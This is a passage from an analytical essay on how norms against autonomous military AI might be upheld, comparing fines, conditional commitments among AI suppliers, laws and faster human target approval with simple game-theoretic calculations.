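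The weakness of a fine is that someone has to discover the breach and be willing to punish it. If inspectors catch only half of breaches, the expected penalty halves and the threshold falls to 25%, well inside the range where norms collapsed. For military AI, the government that would normally impose the fine is also the customer asking for the breach, and in 2026 it punished the supplier that refused. The public could punish companies instead, but the polls suggest it would be least willing to when a rival country had moved first.

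#### Conditional commitments

A company gives up little by signing a conditional commitment, because it doesn't have to refuse anything until enough others have joined. This removes the fear of holding out alone, which is the main obstacle as long as companies would rather all keep the norm than all break it.

After the promise takes effect, each company may still be tempted to break it secretly. Suppose that two suppliers each earn 1 a year while both comply. One that cheats earns *T* a year until the other finds out, after which both abandon the promise and earn nothing more from the arrangement. Each values next year's income at 80% of this year's. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of detection is at least

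*(T − 1)/4*

If cheating yields 20% more than complying, a 5% chance of detection is enough to make the promise worth keeping. The chance has to be 25% if cheating yields twice as much, and 75% if it yields four times as much. When cheating yields more than five times as much, even certain detection within the year isn't enough. Verification therefore has to improve as AI does, and beyond some point it has to be combined with penalties.

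Another difficulty is deciding how many companies must join. If all eight suppliers have to sign and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the agreement has only a 66% chance of taking effect. If six are enough, the chance rises to 99%, but the customer may still be able to buy from the other two. The same decision arises for the shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. Competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer may also violate antitrust law. A commitment about weapons would be especially hard to verify, because the evidence of a breach would usually be on a classified network.

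#### Law

A law can stop substitution within a country. It also means that companies don't have to trust one another, and that an executive can truthfully tell a customer the decision isn't the company's.

A government can exempt its own armed forces from a law, and it can repeal the law if it becomes a burden. A national law also doesn't bind foreign suppliers or enemy armies. A treaty would bind more of them, but five countries left the landmine treaty once they feared an invasion, and autonomous weapons would also be most tempting then. Laws hold up better than promises when the temptation to break them grows slowly, but a sudden threat can still lead governments to abandon them.

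#### Cheaper human control

Technology could also reduce the disadvantage of keeping a person in charge. If a better display let the officer check a target properly in ten seconds instead of a minute, the officer could approve 360 an hour. If the software finds 600 an hour, waiting for approval would then mean giving up 40% of the targets instead of 90%. That would make the norm easier to keep, even for people who care little about it.

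The improvement lasts only until the software gets faster again. At 6,000 targets an hour, the same officer would hold up 94% of them. There is also a limit to how quickly anyone can seriously decide whether to kill. Jungherr and colleagues point to research suggesting that time pressure can make human oversight of military AI a formality, and a display designed for speed could easily have that effect. Making human control easier helps most with decisions that don't have to be fast, such as choosing targets days before an attack.

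Committed people could help restore the norm after it collapses, if the cost eventually falls. In the model with rising costs, a population with nobody committed returns to high compliance only when the mean cost has dropped to 0.41. With 20% committed, it returns at 0.57, because the others can join the fifth of the population that never stopped complying. If the cost changes by 0.02 a year, the committed group delays the collapse by two years and brings the recovery forward by eight.
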